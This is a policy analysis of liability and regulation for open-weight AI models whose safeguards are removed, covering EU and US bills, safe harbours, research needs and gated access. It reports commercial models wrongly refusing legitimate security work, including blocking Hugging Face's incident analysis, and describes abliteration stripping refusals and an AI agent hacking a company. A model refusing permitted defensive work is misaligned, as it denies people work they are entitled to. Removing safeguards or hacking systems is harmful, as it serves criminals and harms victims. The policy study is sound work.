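The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Versions of Alder on the market before then fall under rules from 1985, which don't clearly cover software.

Under the European Union's new rules, software is a product whether people download it or use it through the cloud, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. Information is not a product. The text lists media files, e-books and mere source code as examples of information but doesn't mention weights. A court would probably treat Alder's weights as software or a component of it because, although they are only numbers until another program runs them, the two together can perform tasks that an e-book can't. The company selling access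 would find it harder to argue that it supplies only information, because it provides a working service.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. In the original proposal, this exclusion was meant to avoid hampering innovation or research, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. A hobbyist who gives away an altered Alder is therefore probably exempt. The exemption is less certain for a developer that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services, or whose licence restricts what people may do with the model. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial. The company selling access is acting commercially, and it can be liable for a defect in a free model it builds into its service even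 when the model's developer is exempt.

Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it can become its manufacturer. DataGuidance explains that the altered product counts as newly placed on the market. The test in the AI Act's guidelines is mainly how much computing power the modifier used, whereas the directive's test is generally whether the change increases risk. A few minutes' work on Alder could therefore count as a substantial modification under the directive.

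However, unless product safety rules set their own test, a substantial modification must also be a change that the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment. If Alder's developer had written in its assessment that people would remove the refusals, the removal might not count as a substantial modification, and the developer could find it harder to pass responsibility to the modifier. Courts should avoid this reading because it could discourage developers from recording a risk that regulators should want them to record.

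The directive helps victims of crime in two ways. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the victim by pointing out that someone else's act also contributed to the damage. If a case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

The directive still wouldn't help the teacher, because it entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data but leaves purely financial losses to national law. If the customer had used Alder to write a program that erased the teacher's family photographs, the teacher might have a claim against the company. The court would then have to decide how much safety the public is entitled to expect from a model advertised as having no safeguards. If the court looked only at the advertisement, sellers could escape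 liability by promising nothing, which would be unfair to victims who never saw the advertisement.

Gomes expects the directive to make companies liable when they deploy modified models, but says liability does little about non-commercial misuse. The exclusion for free software limits liability for such misuse because it exempts people who modify a model and give it away.

### Liability bills in Congress

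None of the federal liability proposals had become law by early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This seems to fit an AI agent that breaks into someone's computer without being told to. It fits the teacher's case poorly, because the altered Alder did what its user asked. A victim could argue that the developer never intended its model to write scams, but by that standard almost every misuse of a model would count as unintended.

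Other proposals are also mainly about agents. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and didn't add reasonable safeguards. It would also cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. An open-weight developer's liability would depend on whether a safeguard that anyone can remove is "reasonable".

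Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would help the teacher most. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), it would let people sue developers for negligence or under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, and it covers financial harm. It would treat a deployer that substantially modifies a model as a developer. It would also repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law, removing the platform's main defence. An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, would similarly class AI systems as products. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that that bill would set back American AI and the economy.

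The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, published two model bills for states in July 2026. According to its summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026), the strict liability bill would make a developer that releases weights liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any altered version. The bill exempts distributors and companies that deploy the model but leaves existing negligence claims in place. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, had already argued for strict liability for the creators of frontier models.

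The product liability bill would spread responsibility more widely. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers, distributors and deployers could all be liable, and the developer would count as the manufacturer unless a third party altered the model "substantially and unforeseeably". Since people routinely remove safeguards, the change would probably count as foreseeable, leaving Alder's developer responsible.

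| Proposal | Who would be liable | Would it help the teacher? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developers, for models' unintended actions | Probably not; the model followed instructions |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents that hack | No; the customer deceived the teacher without hacking |
| Trump America AI Act draft | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify a model | Possibly; it covers financial harm |
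| Strict liability model bill | Developers, for catastrophic harm | No; the loss is far too small |

In September 2026, senators were also discussing a duty of care that the government would enforce. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That power could change how developers behave before anyone is hurt, but it wouldn't compensate victims.

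Liability laws have been hard to pass. After the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, state bills shifted from liability to transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But Democrats are preparing new federal proposals on company liability for when they take control of Congress in January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### Safe harbours

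A safe harbour protects a developer from some lawsuits if it has taken certain precautions. To qualify under the proposed RISE Act, a developer would have to publish the standing instructions that shape its model's behaviour, along with information about the model's training data, testing, intended uses, limitations and known failures. VentureBeat reports that the developer would lose its protection if it acted recklessly or failed to update the documents within 30 days of a new version or newly discovered flaw.

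The RISE Act is meant for professionals, such as doctors, who use AI in their work and remain responsible for their own mistakes. It doesn't protect developers when people use a model for non-professional purposes, so Alder's developer couldn't rely on it against the teacher.

A safe harbour for open-weight models could require developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data, test the model as an attacker would, and publish the results in general terms. A developer that met these conditions would have a defence if somebody later misused an altered version. The defence would remove the incentive not to test. Developers would also know in advance what the law requires, whereas a jury decides what was reasonable only after harm has occurred.

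The tests are hard to specify. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules, including evaluations of severe risks, rely on methods that don't yet exist. If Congress wrote today's tests into law, developers could keep their protection from liability by passing tests that no longer measured the danger. A regulator could update the tests, but some victims would still receive nothing because the developer had passed them.

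### Who would end up paying?

Economists favour liability because it can make companies take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent, and Lawfare applies this reasoning to AI. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds that liability gives companies a reason to test and protect a model before releasing it. But this works only if those who pay for the harm can reduce the risk.

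In the teacher's case, the people most at fault are the least likely to pay. Suppose a court assigns 80% of the blame to the customer, 15% to the modifier, 4% to the company and 1% to the developer. If each pays only its own share and the first two can't be found, the teacher recovers $3,000. Under joint and several liability, which both the product liability model bill and Senator Blackburn's draft include, the teacher can collect the full $60,000 from any one of them. The developer, whose share is $600, might have to pay the full amount and then try to recover the other $59,400 from people nobody can identify.

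The company selling access could respond to this threat by checking its customers, filtering requests, buying insurance and raising its prices, and honest customers could still use the model. Alder's developer has fewer options, because it can't monitor the copies and free downloads bring in no money to cover a claim. If the expected claims exceeded what it gained from publishing, it would stop publishing. A platform without Section 230 protection might likewise delete every altered model instead of examining each one, because one lawsuit could cost far more than the platform gains from any single upload.

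Withholding Alder would do little to prevent fraud, because fraudsters already have thousands of other models. An American victim who won a judgment against a Chinese developer might never collect it, so most of the pressure to stop publishing would fall on American and European developers. Liability for ordinary crimes would be better placed mainly on companies that sell access to unguarded models without checking their customers, and on modifiers who promote models for crime.

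The case for making developers liable for catastrophic harm is stronger, because they can act to prevent it before release. But a pandemic could cost far more than any developer is worth. A company can't lose more than it has, so the threat of damages would deter it too little, and victims would recover only a fraction of their losses. Lawfare notes that for drugs and medical devices, the United States combines product liability with safety reviews before sale. Reviewing the most dangerous models before publication would similarly address harms too large for any developer to pay for afterwards.

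## What do restrictions cost research and legitimate use?

Security testers, AI researchers, content moderators and writers have lawful reasons to use unguarded models. Most could use alternatives if governments or platforms restricted only versions with their safeguards removed. Restricting all open-weight models would disrupt far more legitimate use, because many businesses and public bodies use them to protect privacy, save money or avoid depending on one supplier.

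### Who uses unguarded models lawfully?

Nobody can count the lawful users because many of the models run on private computers. A report on the website of WNYC, a New York radio station, found mostly anecdotes, such as people on X who said they had used abliterated models to make pornography. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications it found as malicious, but it did not count their users. The best evidence is indirect and concerns how often ordinary models refuse people with good reasons to ask.

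*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. Refusals were most common for system hardening (closing off ways into a computer), at 43.8%, and analysing malicious software, at 34.3%, which are both among the most important tasks.

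The students' wording affected how often models refused. Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms like "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. They also refused more often when students said they were authorised to do the work (21.8%, against 11.6%), perhaps because attackers make the same claim. Tech Against Terrorism, however, found that models complied with terrorist requests more often when the user claimed to be a researcher. The two studies used different models and requests, so both results may be right. The model can't check such claims, but a provider could check them once, when the customer opens an account.

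All three models date from 2024, and the 12.2% includes answers that gave only vague advice. The highest refusal rate, 50% for requests with both an attack term and a claim of authorisation, seems to be based on only about ten requests, judging by the other percentages.

Newer models' safeguards still block defenders, though. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried to reconstruct the attack by using commercial AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The models' safeguards blocked the real attack commands it had to submit, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It later identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, Fortune (2026) reports.

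Because GLM-5.2 is an ordinary open-weight model, the incident is good evidence that defenders need open-weight models but weak evidence that they need unguarded ones. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

SC Media reports that some security firms find unguarded models useful for advanced attack simulations, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. It also reports that Krell, of Suzu Labs, still uses an older closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, because the safeguards on newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of attacks.

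Fine-tuning takes data and skilled staff, so a small firm may find a ready-made unguarded model cheaper. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals as a side effect, so a rule against making altered models could catch firms that fine-tune their own models to avoid using unguarded ones, while a rule against publishing altered models would not. For now, testers can do much of their work with ordinary open-weight models, since GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 rarely refuse cyber tasks. If the developers of these models trained firmer refusals into them, testers would lose more from a restriction on unguarded versions.

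Researchers who study refusal need unguarded models because they have to compare a model with and without its safeguards. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy on dangerous questions by its rate of compliance. For example, a model with 80% accuracy that complies with 10% of requests would score 8%. If removing its safeguards raised compliance to 95%, it would score 76%, so a developer that tested only the released version would miss most of the danger. In tests on Llama models with between 1 and 405 billion weights, removing the safeguards increased dangerous capability much more in the larger models.

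Anthropic did similar research on GLM-5.3 in September 2026. The original model scored about 90% on three public tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. After Anthropic abliterated it, the scores fell to 3%, 2% and 12%, with no significant loss of ability, according to *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026).

Anthropic made its own altered version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, so neither company needed to download a public one. Researchers who study the models already in circulation do need public downloads. Sokhansanj, for example, tested 20 models that other people had modified. Catherine Flick finds the research argument for unguarded models plausible, but says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, "I just don't really buy it", because misuse is hard to prevent once the models are public. Her objection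 is a good reason not to publish the models, but it doesn't apply to making them in a laboratory.

There is much less evidence about content moderators, who may need examples of threats to train their filters. Abliteration.ai advertises to them on its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, but that doesn't show how many use the service or whether it improves their filters.

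Writers and other ordinary users also complain that chatbots refuse innocuous requests. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) measured wrongful refusals by several models with added defences. With one defence, Google's Gemma fully refused more than half of the safe prompts in one test. But that test uses prompts that sound dangerous, and the results varied greatly with the combination of model and defence. A novelist using a typical chatbot would therefore probably meet far fewer refusals. Novelists can also use small unguarded models, which a restriction limited to the most capable models would not affect.

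### Losing unguarded versions or losing open weights

| User | If public unguarded versions disappeared | If open-weight models disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Security tester | Would fine-tune a model or choose one that rarely refuses | Would depend on what closed developers allow |
| Company under attack | Would lose little; an ordinary open-weight model was enough for Hugging Face | Would have to send evidence to a closed service, which might refuse it |
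| Researcher studying refusal | Would have to make altered versions | Could study weights only with a developer's permission |
| Content moderator | Would need a provider that allows this work | Would have fewer providers to choose from |
| Writer | Would rephrase requests or use an old copy | Would have only closed services, which can see the drafts |

The losses in the second column are larger, partly because they affect people who have never wanted an unguarded model. A hospital, for example, can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to anyone. Hugging Face had the same advantage during the break-in, when it analysed a log that referred to the company's own passwords and keys.

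Open weights also keep prices down. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with suitable machines can sell access to a published model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir have argued that running such models in customers' own data centres will help control AI costs, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026).

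The value of this research and legitimate use is harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but they found few studies of open-weight AI. Most of the software in that estimate is unrelated to language models.

Restricting access to model weights would also make independent scrutiny harder. Anthropic could test a competitor's GLM-5.3 without permission because the weights were public, and anyone who doubts the results can repeat the tests. The experiments on filtering training data and removing knowledge also required access to weights. Without that access, outsiders could test a model's answers but would have to trust the developer about how the model produced them.

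Small countries have the most to lose from restrictions. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, and data centres offering AI chips in only 30 of those. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters. A country that can't train its own model can still download one, adapt it to its own language and keep using it whatever happens abroad. By contrast, even AISI lost access to Anthropic's newest models during the June 2026 shutdown.

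### The industry letter

The best-known defence of open weights is a letter that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories published on 24 July 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not on the first list, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. The full text is in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

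The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and give customers control of their data. They say defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They admit that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they don't think prohibition is the answer.

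Hugging Face's experience supports the letter's point about defenders, and the June shutdown supports the one about single points of failure. The letter is less convincing when it compares AI to open-source software, which many people can inspect and fix. Users of open-source software install fixes because the flaws put them at risk, but a criminal with an unguarded model has no reason to install a safer one. Outside researchers have helped to develop better safeguards for open-weight models, but those safeguards don't yet survive a determined attacker.

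The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard would be reasonable for a closed model, because the developer can withdraw it after the first incident. But if an open-weight model could help somebody cause a pandemic, it would be too late to act once the harm had been demonstrated.

Most of the letter doesn't apply to narrower measures. A bank that wants a cheap model in its own data centre, for example, loses nothing if an inference provider has to check who buys an unguarded one. But some signatories have a stake in unguarded models, including Venice, which sells access to them, and Ollama, which has some in its library.

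Tech Against Terrorism's director supports both open release and tighter controls. He considers open-weight models among the most valuable developments in AI because they give organisations privacy, lower costs and independence, and he says that warning about their misuse is not an argument against publishing weights. He wants developers to build safeguards that nobody can remove without ruining the model, and inference providers to check customers who run unguarded models at scale. In his organisation's pilot, the two safest models were Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi. An open-weight developer can therefore train a model to refuse about as well as a closed one, although nobody has shown how to make those refusals last.

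### Do closed developers gain from restrictions?

David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote in July 2026 that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open source competition", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, warned in Tom's Hardware against letting AI companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that these companies called for slower development just as Chinese models were undercutting their prices.

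Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting open models. If the government banned a free model nearly as good as Claude, some of that model's users would start paying Anthropic. OpenAI has the same interest but signed the letter anyway. Its president, Greg Brockman, said he had taken no part in talks with the administration about banning Chinese open models, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Supporters of open weights have commercial interests too, since wider use of these models could increase Nvidia's chip sales, as Shepard (2026) notes.

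A company's claims can be true whatever its motives. Government institutes have tested several Chinese models themselves and also found weak safeguards. Von Thun and Loke accept that the developers' safety concerns are at least partly genuine. Their criticism is a better argument for letting a public body set the rules than for no rules.

Closed developers would also gain much less from a restriction on unguarded versions than from a ban on open weights. Ordinary businesses could still use Alder, the invented 70-billion-weight model, for free after its altered copies were removed. Only customers who needed a model without refusals would be likely to switch, and closed developers mostly don't sell one.

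### Would users move to Chinese models?

Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that if the United States abandoned open-weight models, Chinese ones would spread further and make everyone less safe. Users have already been moving towards Chinese models. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5%, according to the Manhattan Institute. On OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of the text in late 2024, and by April 2026 Chinese developers' models handled more than 45%.

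This shift happened without any American ban on open weights, so restrictions can't be the main cause. Chinese models are cheap, and their licences are permissive. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so its figures probably overstate the change elsewhere. But the trend suggests that many users would choose a Chinese model if American developers stopped publishing theirs.

A ban on American open-weight models could make users less safe, because it would remove some of the safer choices. In American government tests in 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. Programs built on DeepSeek's models were also about 12 times as likely to be hijacked as those built on American models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which such a ban would cover, resisted hijacking at least as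 well as any of the DeepSeek models.

Restricting unguarded versions would cause much less displacement, because ordinary businesses don't use them. Those who do would mostly move to other unguarded copies or to models that rarely refuse, many of which are already Chinese. Closed models that refuse too much probably push more legitimate users towards Chinese models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) points out that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 only after American models had failed it. Sacks cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on, though that is one person's account.

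Gomes worries that restrictions would also push users from auditable services to informal channels and foreign providers. His evidence is mostly about how people evade other restrictions, and includes chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. It shows that people evade bans, but not how many would evade this one. He expects more users to comply if a government also offers a legitimate alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored service.

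Hedlin and the Manhattan Institute also want to increase the supply of American open-weight models. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for performance and safety. The Manhattan Institute would let leading developers cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they regularly published capable models that had passed independent risk evaluations. Either plan would give users a reason to stay with American models, but people could still remove those models' safeguards.

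### Exemptions, gates and vetted access

A research exemption lets people do for study what a rule otherwise forbids. Legislatures write the exemption, and regulators or courts decide who qualifies. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to models developed solely for scientific research. The British offence on tools for making child abuse images instead has defences for particular bodies, such as the police and Ofcom. Courts can easily tell who qualifies for these defences, but independent researchers can't use them.

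An exemption based on conduct would leave out fewer people, because nobody would have to apply or belong to a university. Anyone could alter Alder on their own machines and publish what they learned, but they couldn't publish altered weights above a certain level of capability. Other researchers would have to recreate the altered model to check a result, which is easy with abliteration but could be expensive if the original work involved long retraining. The altered weights could still leak, because every researcher would hold a complete copy. In the United States, a scientist who wanted to publish the weights might have a free-speech claim.

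Gating makes sharing easier by letting verified users download an altered model. A hosting platform could decide who qualifies, or accept the word of universities and professional bodies. Students, hobbyists and researchers in countries the platform knows little about would be most likely to miss out. The more people the platform admits, the sooner someone is likely to leak the model. If each user has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year (an illustrative figure), the chance of at least one leak that year is 18% with 20 users and over 99% with 500. Meta released its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later.

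Vetted access to a hosted model avoids this problem because users never receive the weights. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations this kind of access to its Mythos models for defensive security work. Anthropic chooses the partners, but since June 2026 the US government has also had a say. In July, access was limited to approved American institutions, which left out foreign defenders and many small firms. A company that applies only after an attack begins may not get access in time.

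Outsiders can still get access through a stolen account or a dishonest employee, and the White House reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. But Anthropic can close an account, an option Meta did not have once copies of Llama were circulating.

Providers could use the same arrangement to reduce wrongful refusals on ordinary closed models, by relaxing their filters for verified security firms and moderation teams. Researchers who study how refusal works would gain little, because they need to examine and edit the weights. A developer could let them do so on its own machines, but it would then choose who may look for flaws in its model.
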